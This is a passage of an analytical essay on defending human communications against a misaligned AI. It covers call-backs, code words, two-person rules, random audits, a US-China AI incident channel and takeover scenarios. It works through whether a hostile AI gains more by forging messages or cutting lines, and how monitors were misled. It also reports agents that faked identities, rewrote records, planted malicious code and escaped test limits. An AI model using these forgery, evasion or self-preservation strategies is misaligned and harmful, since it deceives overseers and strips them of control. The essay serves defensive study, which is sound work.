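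The last requirement is equipment that the attacker does not control, and this is where many apparently separate checks fail.

| How the order arrives | How the recipient checks it | What could falsify both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email on an office computer | Internet phone on the same desk | The office network |
| Email on a mobile phone | A call from the same mobile | The phone |
| Email in a summary by an AI assistant | The assistant contacts the sender and reports the answer | The assistant |
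| Email | A landline call to someone who has seen only the same email | The email |
| Email | A visit to the sender | Whatever deceived the sender |

Email and telephone used to be separate, but many office phones now send calls over the same network as the computers. An AI that controlled that network could alter an emailed order and then connect the officer's call to confirm it to a cloned voice. Calling from a mobile avoids the office network, but if the officer also reads email on that phone, malware on it could display a false order, show the right name during the call, and play a cloned voice.

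An AI assistant that both reads the order and makes the check is the most worrying case, because a hostile AI might not have to break into anything. Suppose a ministry uses an assistant to summarise its mail and a laboratory uses one to answer routine calls. If both run on the same misaligned model, it could misreport the laboratory's warning to the ministry and then confirm the false version when the ministry called. Separate accounts, buildings and phone numbers would add almost no independence. At least one person at each end would have to read the original message and speak to the other directly.

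Before relying on a check, staff could try to name one stolen password, faulty machine or program that would falsify both the order and its confirmation. If they can do so easily, failures in the two are probably highly correlated. They should also consider what the person confirming a message knows. A laboratory director can truthfully confirm sending an all-clear that was based on a false log. In that case, a guard who walks into the machine room is a better person to ask.

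### Major Remer's telephone call

On 20 July 1944 a group of German officers tried to overthrow Hitler's government with its own emergency orders, and a phone call helped defeat them. The orders were part of Operation Valkyrie, a plan for the Reserve Army to take control if Allied bombing caused a breakdown of order or foreign forced labourers rebelled. The conspirators had rewritten the plan so that troops would seize ministries, radio stations and telephone offices. A secret declaration announced that Hitler was dead and that treacherous party leaders were trying to seize power, so soldiers who obeyed would think they were defending the state.

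Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under the table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, saw the explosion, and flew to Berlin believing that Hitler was dead. But a heavy table leg had shielded Hitler, and he survived. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief of communications and a fellow conspirator, was supposed to cut off the headquarters from outside contact. He only partly succeeded, because the SS had its own lines, and news of Hitler's survival reached the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, in Berlin.

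The conspirators also received conflicting reports. Fellgiebel phoned to say that Hitler was alive, and Stauffenberg phoned from the airport to say that he was dead. At about four in the afternoon General Friedrich Olbricht issued the Valkyrie orders anyway, though only Hitler or the Reserve Army's commander, General Friedrich Fromm, had the authority to do so. Fromm phoned headquarters, learned that Hitler had survived, and tried to have Stauffenberg arrested, so the conspirators restrained him at gunpoint.

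Major Otto Ernst Remer commanded a guard battalion in Berlin. A general in the plot ordered him to arrest Goebbels. When Remer arrived at Goebbels's office, Goebbels told him that Hitler was alive, and Remer asked for proof. Goebbels phoned Hitler's headquarters and handed Remer the receiver. Hitler, who had given Remer a medal the previous November, told him to crush the revolt. Remer turned his troops against the conspirators, and Fromm had Stauffenberg and several others shot that night.

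Remer could not have exposed the plot by authenticating his orders, since they came from his real superiors. The phone call worked because it bypassed them and reached the one man whose survival settled the question. It also depended on a line that the conspirators had failed to keep cut. With no connection to East Prussia, Remer would have had to choose between a general's order and the word of the man he had come to arrest, and might well have made the arrest. (The check protected a dictator. Verification helps whoever holds authority, which is worth remembering before giving it credit for the result.)

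However, Remer's check was poor by the rules for calling back. Goebbels had an interest in the outcome, and he chose the phone, placed the call and handed over the receiver. Remer should have had one of his own officers call headquarters from another building. This mistake mattered little in 1944, because Goebbels had no easy way to fake Hitler's voice convincingly at a few minutes' notice.

### After voice cloning

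With today's software, Goebbels could have faked Hitler's voice. Hitler left hours of recorded speeches, far more than a cloning service needs, and a good clone fools most listeners. Kevin Tian, a founder of Doppel, which sells protection against such attacks, told CBS News that only 8% of people in one test realised that an AI agent was calling them. Doppel has a commercial interest in a low figure, but even if the figure were much higher, a voice would be weak evidence of who is calling. The conspirators could have used the same technology. If they had controlled the telephone exchange, they could have connected Remer to a clone of a field marshal's voice confirming that Hitler was dead.

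A modern Remer might also hear the real Hitler and decide that Goebbels was playing a recording. CBS News describes a similar reaction to an authentic photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The photograph was released amid rumours that he had died, and some internet users suggested it had been manipulated.

Calling a stored number over an uncompromised line would help even if an AI could forge the voice of the person being called, because the forger would have to be at the other end. If the line might be compromised, the two people need to identify each other by something that an AI could not learn by listening to them.

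Agreed code words are the cheapest option. Two officials meet beforehand and each take a copy of a numbered paper list. Each entry is a pair of words chosen at random from 2,000. During a call, one official asks for entry 17 and the other reads it out. A forger without the list has one chance in four million of guessing it. They then cross out the entry, because an AI that overheard it could use it again. The other official asks for a different entry, so that both have proved who they are. Questions about a shared memory are much weaker, since an AI that has read both officials' email may know the answer.

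Code words do not protect the rest of the conversation. An AI that controls the line could let the real officials exchange code words, then replace one of their voices when the order is given. For important orders, the officials should also read out a one-time tag that would expose any change to the text.

Meeting in person defeats a cloned voice, but it may take too long if the people are far apart. Stauffenberg's journey from East Prussia to Berlin took roughly three hours, and the revolt was over the same night. Officials from a ministry and staff from a laboratory in the same city could meet in perhaps half an hour.

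A courier can deliver a signed order by hand, so the decision-maker doesn't have to travel and the order doesn't pass through a network. The recipient should know the courier by sight or have another way to identify them, because an attacker could send an impostor. A courier also cannot tell whether the sender has been deceived. But one who came straight from the laboratory could describe what the staff there were doing, and might have noticed that the machines in the next room were still running.

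### Which messages to check every time

Calling back about every message would be tiresome, so an office might confirm only a random sample. Suppose an emergency desk checks 10% of its messages and detects every forgery it checks. One forged message has a 90% chance of escaping, but the chance that 50 all escape is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the desk has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one.

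| Forged messages | Chance of catching at least one if the desk checks 10% | Chance if it checks 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

Checks don't have to be perfect to expose a long campaign. If call-backs exposed only 80% of the forgeries they covered, the desk would still have a 98.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. This makes random audits a strong defence against a long deception like the Englandspiel.

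The choice of which messages to check must be unpredictable. If software picks them in advance and the AI can read the list, the AI will forge only the messages that nobody plans to check. Rolling a ten-sided die at the desk after each message arrives would solve this problem at almost no cost.

An audit may also catch a forgery too late. At a 10% audit rate, the desk has a better than even chance of catching at least one forgery only once an attacker has sent seven. An AI that needs only one false all-clear will go undetected nine times in ten.

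**Rare, decisive orders therefore need a check every time.** At six minutes a call, the desk described earlier would need two hours a day to check all 20 messages that ask someone to act or stand down. If the call-backs were sound, this would catch any forged order among them. A random audit of 10% of the desk's 200 daily messages would take just as long but have only a one in ten chance of catching a particular forged order. Checking every order plus a random 10% of the other 180 messages, to catch a longer campaign of false reports, would take a little under four hours.

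The list of messages to check every time should include shutdowns, restarts, cancellations, all-clears, and changes to keys or contact details. All-clears are easy to leave out because they contain no request.

### Delay, fatigue and refused orders

A six-minute call is a short delay when officials have hours to spare. In the earlier example of a delayed warning, the desk had four hours, enough time for dozens of calls before the delay mattered. There would also have been time to visit an office across the city, but a three-hour journey would have used most of the margin. If events may leave less time, officials should prepare codes in advance so that they don't have to choose between a slow check and no check.

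An attacker can use a two-person rule to delay action by making the second person hard to reach. Waiving the rule in emergencies creates a different weakness, because an attacker can forge an order that describes an emergency. The U.S. Air Force allows its teams to depart from the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, and specifies that war-plan exercises do not count. A data centre would need an equally narrow exception, and a named deputy to call before anyone used it.

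Stopping machines could also require fewer approvals than starting them. Wrongly isolating a single data centre may lose a day of computing, while wrongly reconnecting it could let a contained AI escape. One manager could be allowed to isolate a site immediately, with a second person reviewing the decision within an hour, but restarting it would always take two people. This rule would be dangerous for the largest measures, such as switching off a national power grid, which nobody should be able to do alone. An AI might also forge an isolation order to disable the machines its opponents use to monitor it.

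Fatigue can undo a two-person rule even when every order still gets two signatures. After approving 500 genuine orders, the second manager may start signing without reading. If this happens half the time, a forgery that would fool each careful manager one time in five gets past both with a chance of 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%. Two careful managers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would give the same result. If the second manager never reads the orders, the chance rises to 20%, the same as with one careful manager.

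Limiting the rule to important orders reduces fatigue. The data centre could also send its managers occasional forged orders as a test and record how many they approve. That measurement would replace the invented 20%. Hawaii's false alert shows that such tests need care. The organisers should prevent anyone from carrying out a test order on live machines and have a message ready to call off the test.

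Every additional approval also adds another point at which a genuine order can be refused. If two managers must both approve and each independently rejects 5% of genuine orders by mistake, almost 10% will fail. The same conflict between "always" and "never" exists in the nuclear rules. For an AI that wants to stay switched on, a refused shutdown order is as useful as a successful forgery, and the AI could encourage refusals by letting staff discover a few clumsy fakes. A manager who doubts an order should therefore have to call back at once instead of turning it down.

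Strict identity checks for US government benefits have excluded genuine people. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people and analysed 219 online posts about identity checks. They describe how the US Social Security Administration stopped accepting identity checks by phone for many services in early 2025 and required people to use its website or visit an office. The website relied on selfies and uploaded documents, which many blind people could not manage alone. In 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. After protests, the agency dropped the visit requirement for some applications, including those for disability benefits and Medicare.

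Oommen and Sharma cite earlier studies in which blind users kept passwords in unprotected files or relied on other people to get through security steps. A data-centre manager is in a very different position from someone applying for a pension, but officers whose codes often fail will probably find similar shortcuts. If one of them lends a colleague a card and password, that colleague can give both approvals, and the system will record them as coming from two people.

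### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In the RAND exercises, American officials facing a possible rogue AI wanted a back channel to China. The two countries have since agreed to create something similar. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" late on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but says "AI incidents".

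Very little else about the channel is public. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 17 November, the day before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen, public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what a government should do after an alert. The announcement also left out the channel's format, according to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026), so it could carry voice, text or both.

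The Shenzhen meeting did not settle these questions in public. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump said some minimal safeguards would be good but he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* ("President Donald Trump spoke with his Chinese counterpart Xi Jinping").

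In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely trigger for using the US-China channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

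Such notices would need more than a secure line, as another incident described by VOA shows. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Suppose similar agents entered a Chinese power company's network. American officials might consult a falsified log and tell Beijing in good faith that the agents had touched nothing important. The notice would be authentic, and a call-back to Washington would confirm it, because everyone there would be relying on the same log. To catch the error, Chinese engineers would have to compare the notice with the power company's own records.

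Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. No code or signature can provide that assurance, since a government that had attacked on purpose could sign the same denial. Evidence that the recipient can check would be more convincing. For example, Washington could name the servers the agents were using and say when it would disconnect them, and Chinese engineers could see whether the intrusion stopped.

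A third party could exploit the channel too. A misaligned AI that had escaped from an American laboratory might send Beijing a forged notice that the incident was over, or send each capital a false report that the other had attacked. Real notices should be rare and any of them could be decisive, so checking a random sample would be almost useless and each government should confirm every one. An embassy diplomat with a paper code list could confirm each notice to the host government in person, but would need a link home that did not share equipment with the main channel.

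Digital signatures would suit the notices better than one-time tags, which work best between parties that trust each other. Regular signed test messages would also help, because the channel will normally be silent. Nothing public shows whether the two governments have discussed any of these measures. They would have to exchange keys and code lists in person before an incident, because they might have no trustworthy channel during one.

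## Which method a misaligned AI would choose

If officials confirm every decisive message, an AI gains less by forging one, and cutting the lines becomes relatively more attractive. Its choice therefore depends on what defenders have prepared as well as on its own abilities. Even so, there is a fairly strong general argument that a misaligned AI would leave communications running and falsify them. It has four premises:

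- People's inaction is worth more to the AI than their silence.
- Alarm would cost the AI a great deal.
- The AI can forge messages well enough to convince the people who matter.
- The AI needs the same networks itself.

The argument also assumes that the AI plans ahead and compares its options, which may be wrong.

### Inaction and silence

An AI trying to keep running needs people to leave its machines switched on, which doesn't require stopping them from talking. A false all-clear takes away their reason to act, while a dead line makes acting harder but leaves that reason in place. In the earlier example, the laboratory's duty officer sent a colleague out by car when the phone was dead, but had no reason to after a false confirmation.

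However, a blackout often produces inaction too. Most people who lose their connection wait for someone to fix it, and those worried enough to order a data centre shut down can't get the order through. An AI could gain a few hours without interference this way, and it wouldn't have to imitate anyone.

Over several days, a blackout is less useful than a false all-clear, because people who lose contact start looking for couriers and radios, while a false all-clear can last until somebody checks the machines. A blackout could also switch the AI off immediately if a data centre had standing instructions to disconnect its machines whenever it lost contact with the authorities. The AI would have to find out which sites had such instructions before it cut any lines.

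### The cost of alarm

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect AI systems to avoid alarming people. He imagines developers who train a system by rewarding good results and penalising bad behaviour that they notice. To such a system, half-measures that people detect are mistakes. If the system breaks a server and a person marks it down, it could learn not to break servers or to make sure that nobody ever marks it down. Christiano thinks it is unclear which lesson a system would learn.

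Christiano's examples of hidden misbehaviour include writing false logs and tampering with a server so that a remote investigator sees nothing wrong. Both falsify communications. If he is right, a system could learn to do this during training without ever comparing it with a blackout.

But a forgery can cause more alarm than an outage, because most outages have innocent causes and forged orders almost never do. Briefly cutting one building's phone lines might therefore be less risky for the AI than forging a single message, since engineers would probably look for a broken cable.

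This objection applies only to small cuts. Stopping several governments from organising would mean cutting many kinds of channel in many places, which would look much less like an accident. Large-scale forgery is risky too, because each extra message makes exposure more likely. The need to avoid alarm favours falsification most clearly when the AI has to deceive only a few people who can order a shutdown, and has to keep them deceived for longer than an outage would plausibly last.

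### Forging well enough

Cheap software already produces voices that fool most listeners, and an AI that reads an organisation's email would know what a caller ought to say. But the forged call must also be consistent with everything else the recipient can find out.

East Germany in 1989 shows what can happen when people have another source of news. That summer and autumn, state television censored its coverage of the thousands of East Germans leaving for the West, but most of its viewers could also watch West German news. Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula's 2020 study *Sometimes Less Is More* combined weekly surveys of viewers' approval of East German television with daily records of West German news coverage. Viewers disapproved of the censorship when conflicting reports on Western television revealed it. The study concludes that exposed censorship fuelled outrage in the weeks before the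 revolution.

East German television stayed on air, so its censorship resembled covert corruption more than a blackout. The government controlled one channel but not the other, and its distortions made people angrier where they could see both. An AI that falsified a ministry's email but left its phones alone would risk the same reaction. To avoid that, it would have to corrupt both channels or choose recipients who had only one.

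The comparison with East Germany gives defenders limited reassurance. East Germans already watched West German news, so they could check state reports without extra effort, whereas an official has to decide to phone someone. East Germans also knew who ran state television and had distrusted the government for years, while staff at an emergency desk have little reason to doubt a laboratory whose reports have always been accurate. The surveys measured approval of television programmes, and disliking a programme is a much smaller step than shutting down a data centre.

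An AI can probably forge a voice or a written message well enough to fool someone who doesn't check it. If the person does check, the quality of the forgery matters much less than whether the AI also controls the source they check it against.

### The AI's own need for networks

A misaligned AI would run on computers in data centres and would need networks to do almost anything outside them. Its copies would use networks to coordinate with each other, send commands, rent computers, move money and persuade people to help. A blackout could cut all of this off.

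A blackout could also prevent the AI from seeing its opponents' plans, as happened to the Blue side in the Millennium Challenge war game. Falsifying messages would let the AI keep seeing them.

An AI could try to cut people off while keeping its own connections, as Iran's government did in January 2026. Large technology companies also have private links between their data centres, which might keep working after the public phone network failed.

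A selective blackout is possible, but it requires control of the equipment that decides which traffic passes. An AI with that control could often delay or alter messages too, so it would have less need for a blackout. Its human helpers and suppliers would still depend on public networks. Data centres also need electricity, spare parts and repair crews, and the people who provide them rely on phones to coordinate. An AI that cut off a whole region's communications for weeks might lose power to its own machines.

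This dependence could shrink. An AI with its own power supply and robots to make repairs would lose much less in a blackout. One that had already copied itself to hidden machines could also wait out a disconnection, though it could do very little until it got back online.

### When cutting the lines is the better choice

The four premises can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose an AI needs a week without interference. If it falsifies messages and nobody finds out in time, it has a 90% chance of success. There is a 30% chance that somebody does find out. The AI can then cut the lines as a fallback, but people are already alert, so this works only 20% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

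0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%.

If cutting the lines at the start would work 40% of the time, falsifying messages is clearly better, partly because the AI can still cut the lines later. Starting with a blackout gives up the appearance of normality immediately. With these figures, an immediate blackout would be the better choice only if the chance of early exposure were above about 71%.

The table changes the figures to represent four conditions that favour a blackout. The figures are invented and show only how each condition affects the choice.

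| Condition | Forgery exposed too early | Late cut works | Falsifying first works overall | Cutting at once works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 30% | 20% | 69% | 40% |
| The AI needs only an hour | 10% | 20% | 83% | 95% |
| People have already discovered it | 90% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Officials verify messages well | 80% | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| The AI can manage without the network | 30% | 60% | 81% | 90% |

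An AI that is short of time benefits from the simplicity of a blackout. Within an hour, people will have had time for little more than basic troubleshooting, such as restarting their routers. Falsification also works well over an hour, since a few messages may be enough, but it requires the AI to imitate someone, which a blackout does not.

Secrecy loses most of its value once officials know that an AI is acting against them. They will doubt reassuring messages, and a blackout can hardly alarm them further, though it may still slow them down. The AI might instead keep falsifying messages to spread confusion, which is why the two figures in that row are close.

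Good verification also makes a blackout more attractive to the AI, though no more effective. If officials protect their orders with one-time tags, which even a superintelligence could not forge by calculation, and call back about every all-clear, forging a message mostly gives the AI away. Defenders who spend everything on authentication may therefore change the attack they face instead of preventing it. They would still be better off, since the AI's best option in the table falls from 69% to 40%, but they would also need couriers and standing instructions.

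An AI that can manage without the communications network can shut it down without harming itself. If it is also strong enough to win openly, it doesn't need to read anyone's email. But by then the network might matter little to either side.

The AI could also combine the two methods by cutting off a laboratory and sending the ministry a forged notice of planned maintenance to explain the silence. This would take one forged message instead of a long exchange, and the ministry would have no reason to send help until the maintenance was due to end. The ministry could easily check the notice if it could reach the laboratory's network provider by another route. An emergency desk should probably check notices of planned outages as carefully as it checks all-clears.

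### What takeover scenarios assume

Several writers have described in detail how an AI might take control from people. Their scenarios are arguments in the form of stories, which can show that a sequence of events is internally consistent but not how likely it is.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs would not need to be much cleverer than people to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. They could recruit human allies, by deception or other means, and set up computers that people could not easily shut down. Deceiving people requires working communications, but having protected computers would make the AIs less dependent on everyone else's.

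In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a misaligned AI wins people's trust by being useful and hides its aims. In one of the two endings, it attacks only after robots have taken over enough of the economy that it no longer needs people. In the other, the company becomes suspicious and cuts communications between thousands of copies of the AI by locking the shared memory they use to coordinate. The copies can then no longer keep their answers consistent, so investigators who question them separately build a convincing case that the AI has been hiding something.

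Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) describes an AI that conceals its aims from its developer and uses fabricated intelligence to help start a war between the United States and China. The forgery is directed at governments, and it works because each side already half expects the other to strike. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that escapes, works through unwitting people and releases a disease. People then rely on AI more than ever because they need its help to find treatments.

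In all four, the AI depends on people not knowing what it is doing. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors belong to overlapping circles and have read one another's work. Stories also favour patient, hidden villains, because the plot would end early if the AI shut down a phone network in its first week and got caught.

Christiano's talk describes a different route, in which AI systems run most factories, data centres and investment firms, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Few people understand any of it in detail. If many of these systems failed in the same way at the same time, the people nominally in charge might learn about it only from the systems that were failing. The reports officials received would already be false, so no AI would need to intercept messages between them. Christiano calls this plausible but not certain,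 and thinks that if the problems are real, there will probably be clear experimental evidence beforehand.

### The agent that invented supporters

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally obtained some evidence about AI deception outside a simulation. It was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

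Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source project was connected to its target and proposed a change to the project containing hidden malicious code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours.

A bystander spotted the malicious code and said so publicly. The agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second false identity, supposedly an ordinary user of the software, to announce that an independent review had found nothing wrong. This in effect faked the second approval that a two-person rule requires. The first identity thanked the second for the verification.

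The bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and began to doubt his conclusion when two people contradicted him. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The project's maintainer refused the change.

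Demir's check worked because the agent could invent reviewers but could not change what the code did when he ran it. Claude, the assistant he chose, helped him reach the right answer even though the same company made the agent that was trying to deceive him. A check like that would be much less safe if every copy of a model shared the same hostile aim.

Another agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in other runs found the messages and reused the accounts. Because the runs were otherwise separate, this is a small piece of direct evidence that AI agents can depend on public networks to coordinate. It also means the ten runs were not independent.

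AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. AISI found that the incident caused no real-world harm. Because it observed only a few events under unusual conditions, it could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agent understood that the people were real. The Hacker News adds that this first analysis relied on summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may not have been faithful.

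### What the investigators found later

Anthropic and AISI each published a follow-up in October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5 was therefore likely to attack in this situation, but not every model was.

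Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) ("An Anthropic model continued a cyberattack against a real person") reports that the 83% fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it might harm real people. Once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this "momentum". The model's own progress notes had convinced it that its plan was sound.

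AISI ran simulated versions of the evaluation in which it edited the summary of events given to the model to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attack. The different set-ups may explain why Anthropic's result on warnings was more encouraging. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other companies.

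### Four incidents without concealment

Four other incidents in 2026 looked quite different. Four Claude models, including Mythos 5, broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

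Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased, because they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. But it found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no aims beyond the assigned task. Some models tried to stop the task.

Mythos 5 covered its tracks in AISI's test but not in Anthropic's incident. One likely reason is that people stood in its way in AISI's test, where the agent needed a maintainer's approval and somebody had publicly accused it. In Anthropic's incident, the library accepted the malicious package without human review, so the model had nobody to persuade. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* points out that the agent in AISI's test relied mainly on social methods, while the earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI were technical. If this explanation is right,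 deception may appear only when a person becomes an obstacle, as people trying to shut an AI down would be.

In the Mythos 5 case, the model did not try to hide, but false information still reached an overseer. Anthropic later gave the record of the incident to one of its automatic monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An engineer relying on the first result would have believed that almost nothing was wrong, even though the monitor was working and nobody had tampered with its report.

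### From a narrow task to a strategy

In these incidents, a current model invented people, faked a second opinion and removed evidence without anyone telling it to, and it did so against strangers on a real website. This supports the premise about forgery, at least for ability and willingness. The attempt failed, but AISI considered the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases.

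AISI's test provides little evidence about whether an AI would prefer falsification to a blackout, because the agent never had to choose between them. It needed GitHub to stay online so that a maintainer could approve its code. By contrast, a blackout might help an AI that was trying to avoid a shutdown, since its goal would be to keep people from acting.

The agent also did not behave like the careful planner that the general argument assumes. An attacker trying to avoid alarm would have given up once Demir had publicly identified the malicious code, but the agent stayed and argued, which drew more attention to it. This may be the momentum that Anthropic describes. A misaligned AI with the same weakness might keep falsifying messages long after falsification had stopped working, or start a blackout at a bad moment, because it had already taken the first few steps.

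The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only agents that monitoring or a later search found. AISI began scanning about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour, but such a search would be less likely to find a model that deceived people skilfully. The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy deception, so they are poor evidence that AI deception is usually clumsy.

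A better test would give an agent a long task, simulated people trying to stop it, and the ability to either cut off or alter their messages. Researchers could then vary how much time the agent needed, how carefully the people checked their messages, and whether the agent relied on the same network. If the general argument is right, agents should choose a blackout more often as people check more carefully or as the agents need less time.

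In such an experiment, a model that cuts off imaginary officials might not do the same to real ones. Anthropic's simulated versions of its incidents have a similar problem. In those simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they thought the situation was simulated. But Mythos 5 also called real people simulated, so a harmful choice in such an experiment would still be worth taking seriously.
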